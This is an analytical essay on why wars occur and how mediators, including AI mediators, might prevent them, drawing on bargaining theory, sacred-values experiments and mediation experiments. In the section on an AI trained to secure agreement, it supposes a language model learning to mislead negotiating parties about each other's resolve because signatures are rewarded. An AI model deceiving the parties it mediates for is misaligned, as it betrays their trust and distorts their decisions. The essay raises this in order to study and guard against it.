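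War can break out when control of a piece of land, such as a mountain pass or a river, would suddenly shift the military balance. The size of shift needed depends on who sets the terms. If the side that wants more land sets them, even a small shift can make patient parties fight. If the side giving up land sets them, it keeps the gains from peace, which can offset the shift, so war follows only if the shift exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that war destroys. When war destroys a fifth of the value, this threshold is again 0.25.

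The promise that cannot be enforced may also be one between rivals inside the same country. Suppose whoever governs A gets 90% of its wealth and the opposition gets 10%. The present leaders have a 30% chance of staying in power if they make peace, but a 90% chance if they fight and win. If B offered them the whole territory, they could expect 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Fighting would bring them 0.6 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.39, so they would refuse even a complete surrender. Peace would leave the country better off, and the opposition could promise to share the benefits with the outgoing leaders, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once in office.

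Peace agreements in civil wars normally require rebels to weaken themselves by disarming, after which the government can take back what it conceded. *Civil War Termination* (2013) concludes that rebels must therefore often fight for all or nothing, whereas states that fight each other usually keep their armies after a peace deal. In Colombia, the FARC guerrillas helped to found a legal party, the Patriotic Union, during peace talks in 1985. Over the following years, paramilitaries and members of the security forces killed thousands of the party's members and supporters. The FARC did not hand over its weapons until 2017.

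Fearon's *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* (2004) also uses a government's inability to guarantee its promises to explain why some rebellions last for decades. It covers 128 civil wars, including 21 in which a minority on a country's periphery fought over land or resources against a state dominated by another group, often after settlers from that group had moved in. Those 21 wars lasted a median of about 23 years, compared with just under six for the rest. The government can grant such a region autonomy when the rebels are strong and withdraw it later. Some long wars may also continue partly because the fighters can afford them. The median was 28 years in the 17 wars in which rebels relied heavily on contraband such as cocaine or diamonds.

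Powell describes another cause, which doesn't require a shift in power. Armies are expensive even when they do not fight. If two patient states together spend more each year on deterring each other than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers to attack, hoping to win and then do without most of its army. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to either war or some form of dictatorship. He wrote to his secretary of state that they might then have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

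### Testing the theory

The two explanations are hard to separate in historical wars, because governments that fear a shift in power usually have secrets as well. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of each on the risk of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts. When power was about to shift, however, private information made no significant difference. This fits Powell's theory, but secrets may have had an effect too small for the experiments to detect, and they may matter more when no shift is coming. The participants also made no decisions that put lives at risk.

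Quek therefore compared the results with the Japanese government's deliberations before the Pacific War and found that the two kinds of evidence agreed. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japanese planners expected their navy, then about 70% as strong as the American one, to fall to about 30% by 1944. Even a generous American offer would have left Japan dependent on American restraint a few years later. But the United States also demanded that Japan withdraw from China, which Japan's army refused to do, so fear of growing weaker was probably not the only reason for the attack on Pearl Harbor.

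Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) accept that first-strike advantages and preventive war have the same logic. They object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem, unless one side destroys the other. In their own model, war is a series of battles, and the wish for peace encourages surprise attacks because an attacker expects its victim to settle soon afterward, which limits the attacker's losses. Peace can hold without a guarantor only when fighting has destroyed so much that neither side gains from another attack. Their model does not include a mediator, but if they are right, a mediator known for ending wars quickly could make starting one more tempting.

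### A mediator that knows everything and has no power

Even an AI mediator that had read every file in both defence ministries and never made a mistake could not prevent the war in the example with a shift of 0.3. It would calculate that A will be able to get 0.72 a year and that B therefore does better to attack now, but the example already assumes that both sides know this. A better treaty would not help, because A could demand more a year later whatever the treaty awarded to B. Hörner's mediator reduced the risk of war by controlling what each player learned about the other, but here there is nothing left to conceal.

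A mediator could do more if the shift were smaller. With a shift of 0.2, any bargain next year will leave B with between 0.16 and 0.36, and B will wait only if it expects more than 0.32. If both sides assume that they will split the gains from peace equally, B expects 0.26 and attacks. A mediator could show A that asking for half the gains would lead B to attack, and could propose terms that leave B with 0.34. A would then have 0.66, slightly more than the 0.64 it could expect from fighting, so the terms could hold without a guarantor.

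Information also helps more when a state can choose whether to become stronger. Political Violence at a Glance introduces work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the most dangerous shifts in power come from deliberate arming, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If B could detect such a programme, B's threat to attack would deter A from starting one. War becomes likely when B has to guess whether A has a programme, as the United States did with Iraq in 2003. A mediator could prevent that kind of war if both sides let it inspect A's laboratories. But inspections would work only if B was able and willing to attack, and they would not help if A was gaining power through faster economic growth.

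Larger shifts require a change in the situation itself, such as slowing the shift down. If A's chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in ten equal yearly steps, B could receive most or all of the income in the meantime. B would then fight only if its yearly discount factor were above about 0.994, meaning that it valued income a year away almost as much as income today. Arms control agreements can spread out a build-up in this way, and so can a plan under which rebels disarm in stages while the government carries out its own promises. However, each stage must be small enough that neither side gains by stopping there.

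A second possibility is to penalize breaking the deal. In the example, B loses only 0.04 a year by waiting. If A lost an additional 0.05 a year by using force, A could expect no more than 0.67 from a war, and B could keep 0.33. The penalty need not be large, but A must be sure of it. An outside power could threaten it, or a bank could hold a deposit from A. Some proposals would have an AI help impose the penalty.

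The parties could also increase the surplus from peace. If cooperation brought in an extra 0.05 a year that a war would wipe out, perhaps from a power station that needed both sides to run it, B could keep up to 0.33 and would no longer gain by attacking. An AI might help here by searching through thousands of possible packages, since people negotiating over a border may not think of a power station. But the extra income must depend on continued peace, because if A could capture the station and run it alone, the station would be another reason to fight.

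## The view that some values cannot be exchanged

If two enemies run a power station together, each has a reason to keep the peace, provided that both weigh what they would lose. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges argue that on some questions people follow a moral rule instead, as most parents would if a stranger offered to buy their child, and that a higher offer only offends them more. If Atran and Ginges are right, a mediator who keeps improving the terms may be driving the parties further apart.

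### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to price things that nobody sells. They surveyed the public to work out, for example, what an oil company should pay for a ruined beach. A survey might ask what tax cut would make up for losing a nature reserve. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes two problems with these surveys. Many people answered that no amount would be enough, because they saw the money as a bribe. People also offered about as much to save one lake in Ontario as to save every lake in the province.

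Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that people with protected values hold absolute rules about actions and pay less attention to consequences. Someone whose rule forbids felling old forest breaks it whether they fell one acre or five. Following such a rule can increase the damage. In one scenario that Iliev and colleagues describe, opening a dam would wipe out two species of fish but save twenty others downstream. A fair number of people with a protected value would leave the dam shut.

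Psychologists usually identify these values with a single question that describes an act and offers three answers: I do not oppose this, it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or it is unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer holds a protected value on that issue. About a third of the Northwestern University students whom Iliev and colleagues studied picked it for abortion. Respondents give up nothing by choosing that answer, and most research on sacred values relies on this question or a similar one.

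Also in 1997, Fiske and Tetlock pointed out in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it offensive to be asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people react to someone who makes such a comparison. In one scenario, a hospital administrator had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital $1 million. Participants disliked an administrator who kept the money, even more so if the decision took a long time. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide.

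Tetlock and colleagues explain the difference by saying that "to compare is to destroy." On this view, a man who works out what a friend is worth to him in dollars has already betrayed the friend, even if he decides to keep him. This is a problem for the mediator in Hörner's model, or for any AI that begins by privately asking each party for the least it would accept. A party with a sacred value may find the question as insulting as a low offer, and may think less of itself for having considered it.

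Tetlock and colleagues note that what a community says about its values may differ from what its members do when they have to choose, and some researchers have concluded that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred". Most of the evidence came from American undergraduates responding to invented dilemmas. Atran and Ginges wanted to study real values in conflicts with real enemies.

### Experiments with settlers, refugees and students

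Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals, and the researchers classed those who ruled out any trade, however much it might benefit their own people, as moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes inside Israel. More than 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

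The researchers then divided each group at random into thirds. In one of the two experiments with settlers, each third saw a different version of the same deal:

- **Compromise alone:** Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria, the settlers' name for the West Bank. It would take in no refugees, and there would be a Jewish state of Israel and a Palestinian state.
- **Compromise plus money:** The terms were the same, and the United States would also give Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
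- **Compromise plus a symbolic concession:** The terms were the same, and the Palestinians would also "give up any claims to their right of return, which is sacred to them".

The symbolic concession would be a large one for the Palestinians, but it would bring the settlers almost no material benefit, since the deal already keeps the refugees out of Israel. The other experiments followed the same plan. In one, researchers asked the students to accept the loss of Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem. In the second version of the deal, Israel would pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would formally declare that it was giving up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

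Adding money to the deal made participants who were not absolutists less angry and disgusted at it and less inclined to support violence against it, as bargaining theory would predict. Among absolutists, it increased both anger and support for violence. The pattern held for settlers, students and refugees. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011), in *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, add that the settlers whose opposition softened had moved to the West Bank for cheaper housing or a better quality of life, while those whose opposition hardened believed that God had entrusted the land to them.

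A symbolic concession by the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. The researchers measured extreme reactions as odds, which are the number of people who react in a certain way divided by the number who do not. The last column of the table converts the result into numbers of people, assuming that 30 in every 100 absolutists would have reacted this way to the compromise alone.

| Absolutists | Reaction | Odds multiplied by | 30 in 100 would become |
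|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian students | Intense anger and disgust at the deal | 0.518 | 18 |
| Israeli settlers | Intense support for a violent response | 0.25 | 10 |
| Palestinian refugees | Joy on hearing of a suicide attack | 0.519 | 18 |

### Could ordinary bargaining explain the results?

A defender of Fearon or Powell could reply that an enemy that gives up something it values deeply may be sending a credible signal that it means to keep its word. The absolutists might then be weighing gains and losses, and welcoming the deal because it looks more likely to last.

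Ginges and colleagues had asked participants how likely the two sides were to carry out the deal peacefully and successfully. Symbolic concessions did not seem to raise that confidence. So the absolutists' anger fell even though they thought the deal no more likely to work, and neither Fearon's account of secrets nor Powell's account of broken promises can explain that. The survey may have missed a small increase in confidence. But the 2011 review also reports a separate test in which participants saw no material value in the symbolic concessions, and it concludes that the concessions worked by making the people who had to compromise feel less humiliated.

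The experiments have clear limits. The deals were hypothetical, and the participants only reported their feelings and guessed how much violence their own people would support. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so absolutists may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they trust foreign governments. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes a more realistic case. Shortly before Israel evacuated its settlers from Gaza in 2005, the researchers showed them the compensation the government was actually offering. The offer made the settlers more willing to use violence against their own government.

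Ginges and colleagues also relied heavily on one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce a result. The effects of money remain statistically significant when the p-values are doubled. The evidence that symbolic concessions reduce support for violence is weaker. For the settlers' average support, the p-value was about 0.06 and would be about 0.12 on a two-tailed test, although the fall in their intense support was clearer. Among the students, Ginges and colleagues report that concessions reduced anger but do not report a fall in support for violence.

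The most important limit for a mediator is that people can become less outraged without consenting to an agreement. For example, someone who no longer feels joy at a suicide attack may still vote against the treaty.

### Repeating the experiments elsewhere

Offers of money have also backfired in studies in Indonesia, India and Iran. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* reports that students at Indonesian madrassas, or Islamic schools, became less willing to compromise over Islamic law when researchers offered a material incentive. The 2011 review lists the same effect among Indian Muslims over Kashmir and among Hindus over the site of the Babri Mosque in Ayodhya, which many Hindus regard as the birthplace of the god Ram. Symbolic concessions had less consistent effects in India. Sonya Sachdeva, one of the researchers, says in DNA India's *In a sacred tug of war* that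 Hindus in particular preferred symbolic trades to taboo ones, but Muslims seemed more willing to concede the Ayodhya land for a mixture of the two.

Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, found that some Iranians had recently come to regard their country's nuclear programme as sacred, and that these people disliked deals to end it more when the deals included money. The study had only 75 participants and did not distinguish nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, therefore ran two larger experiments online, with 1,418 people answering about energy and 579 about weapons. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added the threat of further UN sanctions if Iran refused.

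About 14% regarded nuclear energy as sacred. In this group, people shown a version of the deal with money or a threat approved of it less and expected more public anger than people shown the basic version. The money and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers combined them. They also asked whether the deal seemed intended to mislead Iranians. Controlling for the answers did not change the results, which counts against the idea that people rejected the money because they suspected a trap.

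The second experiment did not reproduce the effect. About 13% of its participants regarded nuclear weapons as sacred, but neither money nor sanctions made them angrier. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that this may be because Iranians connect energy more closely with sovereignty and religion. However, only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the value sacred, too few to detect a modest effect, and a direct comparison did not establish that the two experiments' results differed. The result for energy was not strong either, since the fall in approval had a one-tailed p-value of 0.04, or 0.08 on a two-tailed test, though the rise in anger was clearer. The $40 billion also did not win over participants for whom the programme was not sacred, whereas money did win over such participants in the West Bank.

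Iran's government later made a material deal, accepting limits on uranium enrichment in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions while insisting on its right to enrich. The views that a seventh of the respondents held about nuclear energy did not prevent an agreement that did not require Iran to give up that claim.

Nearly all these studies come from one network of researchers and share authors and methods. A separate team has tested a related claim in Ukraine, that people refuse certain concessions whatever the consequences. In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians to judge hypothetical strategies whose features varied at random (*At any cost*, 2024). Participants rejected political and territorial concessions regardless of how many soldiers and civilians would die or how great the nuclear risk was. According to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, 79%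 opposed every option that led to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, returned to largely the same places between December 2024 and January 2025 and questioned 2,580 people. Ukrainians still categorically refused Russian control, but they had become less opposed to neutrality and to giving up territory, which they had refused regardless of cost in the summer of 2022. A mediator who treated all three issues as equally sacred, or equally negotiable, would have been wrong. These experiments did not offer anyone money, so they don't show whether such an offer would backfire.

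### Devoted actors

In *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) contrast the "rational actors" of strategic theory with "devoted actors", who make extreme sacrifices out of proportion to their chance of success. Ginges and colleagues' 2011 review describes an experiment that suggests how such people reason about war. American students and people in Lagos imagined that a foreign country was holding 100 of their compatriots, and said how many hostages a response would have to save for them to support it. They required negotiation to save a majority, but an armed attack had to save only one on average. Supporters of Hamas later gave similar answers. If people judge talks by results and fighting by whether it is right, mediators will lose more support after a failed round of talks than generals will after a lost battle.

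Atran's later work adds a second factor, identity fusion, which is the feeling that one's own identity and a group's are the same. Researchers measure it by showing people a small circle for themselves and a large one for the group, and asking how much the two should overlap. Atran reports that people who are fused with a group and also hold a sacred value are the most willing to make sacrifices. They made up about a third of residents surveyed in two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, and about a fifth of Gazans surveyed after 15 months of war. In Taiwan in 2025, they made up 49% of 613 reservists, emergency workers and others who would be directly involved in an invasion. Among Spaniards, for whom the sacred value was democracy, they made up 12%, and only after researchers had reminded participants of terrorist threats.

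Most of these figures come from what people say they would do. Atran's interviews in Iraq between 2015 and 2018 come closer to behaviour, because the researchers could compare what fighters said with their casualties and time at the front. Fighters for the Islamic State and for the PKK, a secular Kurdish movement, both dismissed numbers and weapons and said that spiritual strength decided wars. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* used brain scans and found that supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, had less activity in a region associated with deliberate control when deciding about sacred values than about others. This fits the theory, but lower activity in that region does not prove that someone is following a moral rule.

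Atran objects that Fearon sets aside the cases that matter most. Fearon allows that domestic politics or irrationality can make an issue impossible to divide in practice, but leaves these causes out of his theory. Atran's main historical example is Britain in May 1940, when the War Cabinet decided not to negotiate with Germany although the army was trapped at Dunkirk. France, which Atran thinks had lost its will to fight, settled with Hitler within weeks. The example is less decisive than he suggests because Hitler had already broken the Munich agreement, so Powell's theory also predicts that Britain would refuse a deal, as Atran concedes. France also lacked the protection that the Channel gave Britain.

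The theory explains fighters and their supporters, but Atran says that it does not try to model the strategy of leaders, who are the people a mediator usually meets. In February 2007, Atran and colleagues went to Syria, the Palestinian territories and Israel to propose trade-offs to leaders in person. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused a peace without a right of return, and refused more emphatically when they added American money to the offer: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because something would still have to be done about the houses and land.

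Benjamin Netanyahu, who then led the Israeli opposition, said he would seriously consider a state of Palestine along the 1967 borders if all the main Palestinian factions recognised the right of the Jewish people to an independent state. But he also wanted changes to Palestinian textbooks, and borders that kept shoulder-fired missiles out of range of Israel's main airport. For the leaders, then, a symbolic concession opened the way to material bargaining but did not replace it. The land within missile range of the airport is an example of Powell's problem, in which a piece of territory shifts the military balance.

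Either man may have been posturing, since a leader loses little by naming a condition he expects the other side to refuse. Atran replies that leaders follow their public on sacred values, and cites more than twenty years of polling in which Hamas turned to violence after Palestinian support for it rose. But people can be more flexible than their principles suggest. In the January 2025 survey of Gaza, most people remained committed to the right of return, but most also thought a realistic settlement would fall short of eliminating Israel.

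### What a sacred value does to the bargaining range

The claim that a value is beyond price can be stated precisely. Suppose B owns a hill that A wants. Write each outcome as (k, m), where k is 1 if B keeps the hill and 0 if B gives it up, and m is everything material that B ends up with, including money, trade and safety. If B's attachment to the hill is merely strong, B will sell it for some amount V or more. If A would pay up to W, and W is at least V, they can agree on any price from V to W. If W is less than V, a rich third party can make up the difference, as the United States would have done for the settlers.

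If the hill is sacred in the strictest sense, B ranks (1, m) above (0, m′) for every m and every m′, and compares material goods only when the outcome for the hill is the same. Economists call this ranking lexicographic because dictionaries also order words by their first letter before considering the rest. No payment can then persuade B to give up the hill, so the bargaining range for it is empty however large W is. Threats also fail if B cares first about its chance of keeping the hill, because it would fight for a 1% chance rather than hand the hill over.

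The consequences are just as severe when both sides hold the same territory sacred and could divide it. In the earlier example, where A would win a war with probability 0.6, the range ran from 0.48 to 0.68 because each side would take less than it could expect to win in order to avoid the destruction. Now suppose each side cares first about how much of the land it holds, and considers the costs of war only to break a tie. A refuses any share x below p, its chance of winning, and B refuses any share below 1 − p. Together these conditions require

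x ≥ p and 1 − x ≥ 1 − p,

so x must equal p. The range shrinks from a width of 0.2 to the single point 0.6.

With ordinary values, A and B could both be overconfident in this example and a settlement would still be possible, as long as their estimates of their own chances added up to no more than 1.25. With sacred values, the estimates may not add up to more than 1, so even slight overconfidence could rule out a settlement. A joint forecast from an AI mediator would therefore be more useful than with ordinary values, but it would have to remove all the overconfidence. The exception is a war that might ruin the sacred thing itself, such as a shrine. Protecting it would then give both sides a reason to settle, and some of the range of possible settlements would return.

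Even when no deal over the hill is acceptable to both sides, they may still be able to agree on other things. Suppose two villages dispute a pasture and a spring. If one holds the spring sacred and the other mainly wants the pasture, they could settle quickly. An AI that searches a trillion packages can still help if it knows which values are sacred and rejects every package that violates one. If both villages hold the spring sacred, there may be no packages left.

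However, the evidence for the strict ranking is less clear-cut than the ranking itself. The table compares the ranking's predictions with what Ginges and colleagues found when they added something to a deal that required giving up a sacred value.

| How people treat the value | Effect of adding money | Effect of a symbolic concession by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| As a strong preference | Less opposition, and consent at a high enough price | None, if it brings no material benefit |
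| As ranked above everything else | None | None |
| As absolutists did in 2007 | More opposition | Less extreme opposition |

Lexicographic ranking explains why a payment fails but not why it offends, since someone who will lose the hill anyway should still prefer to get a billion dollars for it. Explaining the offence requires treating the payment itself as a wrong, as in Tetlock's theory. The Sioux refusal of the money for the Black Hills is also easier to explain by a rule against the act of selling, since the tribes lack the hills whether or not they take the money. But they may also be protecting a small chance of getting the land back, which a lexicographic ranking would place above any sum.

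If people literally ranked a sacred value above everything else, daily life would be impossible. Iliev and colleagues imagine a parent who ranks a child's safety this way and would break into a closed drugstore for a thermometer, risking prison to check for a fever. Someone with two sacred values would have no way to choose when they conflicted. Ginges and colleagues argue that people weigh sacred values against each other but will not weigh them against money, and they do not claim that these values are infinite either.

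Eswaran and Neary (2018), in *On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods*, reject the lexicographic model for a similar reason. They grant that it may describe exceptional people who would die for a cause, and that negotiation with them may be impossible. But they argue that most people make some trade between the sacred and the material, if only through what they are prepared to give up in a conflict. In their own model, money cannot buy the sacred good, but each government can pay for a campaign that softens its people's attitude to the other side's values. The two sides can negotiate only if both governments pay for such campaigns.

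If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they end up with the same division that a war would have produced, without the losses of fighting. Whether they reach a settlement depends on the weaker side. A much weaker side expects so little from a settlement that it has no reason to mount the campaign. The same happens when it believes that the third party running the talks favours its enemy.

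## Whether more honest information brings more agreement

If the two sides were only hiding facts from each other, a third party that knew both sides' secrets could end most disputes, and campaigns to soften a people's attitudes, like those in Eswaran and Neary's model, would be unnecessary. Hörner and colleagues proved that a mediator can sometimes make war less likely just by hearing confidential statements. Economists have since tested whether real people behave as the theorem requires.

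### The mediation theorem in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, recruited 144 participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, a computer paired them at random and told each one privately whether they were strong or weak. The pair then had to divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, they fought, which destroyed 30 points. A strong player got the remaining 70 against a weak one, and two players of equal strength got 35 each.

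Each participant played 20 rounds of direct talks, in which the two players told each other "strong" or "weak", or stayed silent, and then made their demands. In another 20 rounds, they sent the same messages privately to a computer, which proposed a division or ended the talks. The computer ran the program that the theorem identifies as best, and the researchers displayed its rules to everyone throughout. In a third set of rounds, another participant mediated without a program, but could only propose 50–50 or 70–30 in either player's favour, or end the talks.

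In half of the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong. If both players claimed to be weak, the program proposed 50 points each. If one claimed to be strong and the other weak, it proposed 70–30 in favor of the strong player five times in eight and 50–50 otherwise. If both claimed to be strong, it proposed 50–50 half the time and otherwise ended the talks, which meant a fight. In theory, everyone then tells the truth and accepts every proposal, and 87.5% of pairs avoid a fight.

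In the other sessions, only one player in three was strong. A weak player was then more likely to face another weak one, which made lying more tempting, so the program had to be harsher. It always ended the talks when both players claimed to be strong, and it ended them a quarter of the time when one claimed to be strong and the other weak. The theoretical rate of peace was lower, at 77.8%.

| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer |
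|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that avoided a fight (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Pairs that avoided a fight (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

Confidentiality made weak players about twice as likely to admit weakness to the computer as to their opponents, but the pairs did not fight any less often. The small difference between the computer and direct talks could easily be due to chance, and the human mediators did somewhat worse than direct talks.

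### How small lies undo the theorem

When half the players were strong, the computer's scheme failed in two ways. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer often received two claims of strength and ended the talks. Strong players who had told the truth also refused more than a third of the even splits the computer offered them.

Those refusals were reasonable. If everyone is honest, the theorem's program makes an even split worth exactly as much to a strong player as fighting. But if four in ten weak players lie, more of the players who receive an even split are weak. Fighting is then worth about 51 points to a strong player, who does better to refuse the split.

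Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect when mediation works better than direct talks because the mediator's offers preserve uncertainty. Participants were more peaceful than this result predicts, since strong players who had told the truth still accepted 64% of even splits.

The participants were not confused either. Almost nobody turned down an offer that was plainly better than fighting. The share of players who lost less than 5% of their possible earnings through imperfect play was 93% when they were strong and 64% when they were weak. Individual mistakes reduced earnings only slightly, but together they caused many fights.

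In the sessions with fewer strong players, about three in ten strong players hid their strength and then mostly refused the even splits that followed. They lost nothing by this, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak one with or without a fight. Casella and colleagues suggest that these players may have preferred to decide for themselves whether to fight instead of leaving it to the computer. A government might also prefer to decide for itself instead of relying on a machine that can end peace talks at random.

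A designer could give strong players a clear reason to accept by offering the even split to fewer unequal pairs. That would make lying more profitable, so the program would have to end more talks between strong players to discourage it. Casella and colleagues think such a program might do better in practice than the theoretical optimum. An AI mediator with records of many earlier disputes could estimate how often people lie and use that to decide how strong to make the incentive to accept, but governments do not fight often enough to provide good estimates.

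Other experiments give mixed results. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) studied a game in which only one player has a secret and nobody can start a fight. A mediator that garbled some of the messages led to more truthful reporting and moderately higher payoffs. *When Does Mediation Work?* (Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, presented in 2026) had pairs bargain after a task in which the better performer might have worked harder or just been luckier. Advice from a neutral human mediator did not systematically produce more, faster or fairer agreements. Preliminary results suggest that it helped people who trusted the mediator, though such people may also be easier to bargain with.

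The computer mediator in the Columbia experiment did not know which players were strong. If it had, it could have proposed 70–30 to every unequal pair and 50–50 to every other pair, and nobody would have gained by refusing. In the experiment, weak players accepted an offer of 30 points 89% of the time when half the players were strong, and 80% of the time when a third were. If they had accepted at the same rates with an all-knowing mediator, and everyone else had always accepted, about 95% and 91% of pairs would have avoided a fight. So in a game where secrets are the only obstacle, a mediator that knew the truth would end most of the deadlock, but asking players confidentially does not reveal enough of the truth.

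### Why a mediator that only wants peace is not believed

A mediator that learns the truth must also convince the parties of it. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) compares two envoys who carried nearly the same message. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's president, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. The Russians told President Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

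Kydd's explanation is that Haig sympathised with Britain and would have given the warning whether or not it was true, while Russia sympathised with Serbia and had no reason to frighten it into unnecessary concessions. But Milošević also had more evidence than Galtieri, since NATO had been bombing his country for weeks, so the comparison does not prove that the envoy's sympathies made the difference.

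Neutrality does not solve the problem. Suppose A holds 60% of a territory and B might fight for more. A would win a war with probability 0.4, and the war would do A damage worth 30% of the territory. Only B knows how much damage it would suffer, which is equally likely to be anything from nothing to 40%. B prefers war to the present division if that damage is below 20%, so there is an even chance that its threats are a bluff.

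A mediator learns from its own sources, which are right 60% of the time, that B is probably bluffing. If it tells A this and A believes it, A's best proposal is to keep 50% of the territory, and the mediator would expect a 20% chance of war. If it instead tells A that B is determined to fight, A proposes to keep only about 42%, and the chance of war falls to about 3%. These figures follow from Kydd's formulas and the values he uses to illustrate them.

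A mediator that cares only about preventing war will therefore say that B is determined, whatever it has learned. A knows this, so it ignores the warning even when it is true. A will believe the mediator only if the mediator also wants A to keep territory. In this example, if the mediator minds the losses from war as much as A does, it must care about A's share of the territory between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as A does. Such a mediator would tell A if B were bluffing, so A can believe it when it says that B is determined.

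Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a state that challenged another did worse when the mediator was the challenger's ally. This fits the theory, but Kydd concedes that many of those mediators were great powers, which could also have bribed or threatened their allies.

Kydd objected to earlier versions of the theorem that Hörner and colleagues later developed because the mediator in them is "really an automaton". The theorem requires the mediator to abandon some talks that could still succeed, which Kydd argued a diplomat who wants peace would not do. An experiment at Columbia by Casella and colleagues partly supports him. Human mediators received 60 points for an accepted proposal, 20 for a rejected one and 40 for ending the talks, so walking out was sometimes worthwhile. Yet when half the players were strong and both parties to a dispute claimed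 to be, the human mediators walked out only 36% of the time, compared with 50% for the computer.

### What this means for an AI trained to secure agreement

Kydd says no diplomat can be an automaton, but an AI mediator could be one if the parties could verify that it followed a fixed rule. But a company that trained a language model by rewarding it for every signed agreement would give it the same motive as Kydd's neutral mediator. If telling each side that the other would never give way produced more signatures, training would reinforce that behavior, even if nobody intended the system to mislead. A more capable model would probably be better at finding misleading wording that produced signatures, so parties who knew how it was trained would have more reason to doubt it.

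The company could instead reward the model for accurate statements about each side's resolve. But a successful lie is hard to detect, because if A makes an unnecessary concession and B signs, neither side finds out that A could have kept more. A warning about the other side's resolve is tested only when talks fail. A company could run simulated disputes in which it knows each side's limits, measure how often the model exaggerates, and publish the results. Governments would still have to believe that the model behaved the same way in real negotiations.

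Reputation could also keep a mediator honest. In a later model, Kydd (2006) found that a mediator's wish to preserve a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited amount of bias or indifference to the issue. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible because a free press is more likely to expose their deceptions. An AI that mediated thousands of disputes would have a larger reputation to lose than any envoy. It could also keep a complete record of what it told each side, but an auditor could check that record only by reading what the parties had told it in confidence.

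Kydd's argument also suggests a use for an AI that advises one side, because a party has more reason to believe its own adviser than a mediator about whether the other side is serious. An AI mediator could show its evidence to each party's own AI, with the other side's permission. If Argentina's analysts had told Galtieri that the British would fight, he might have listened.

### Trials of AI mediators

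The best-known early trial of AI mediation tested a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the study in *Science* in 2024. The trial had little to do with secrets. People in small groups each wrote down an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted statements the group might agree on, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

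The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions tended to move closer together. However, they didn't have to give anything up to endorse a statement or stand to gain by hiding an opinion. The study showed that a language model could write wording that people with different views would accept, which is useful to a mediator drafting an agreement.

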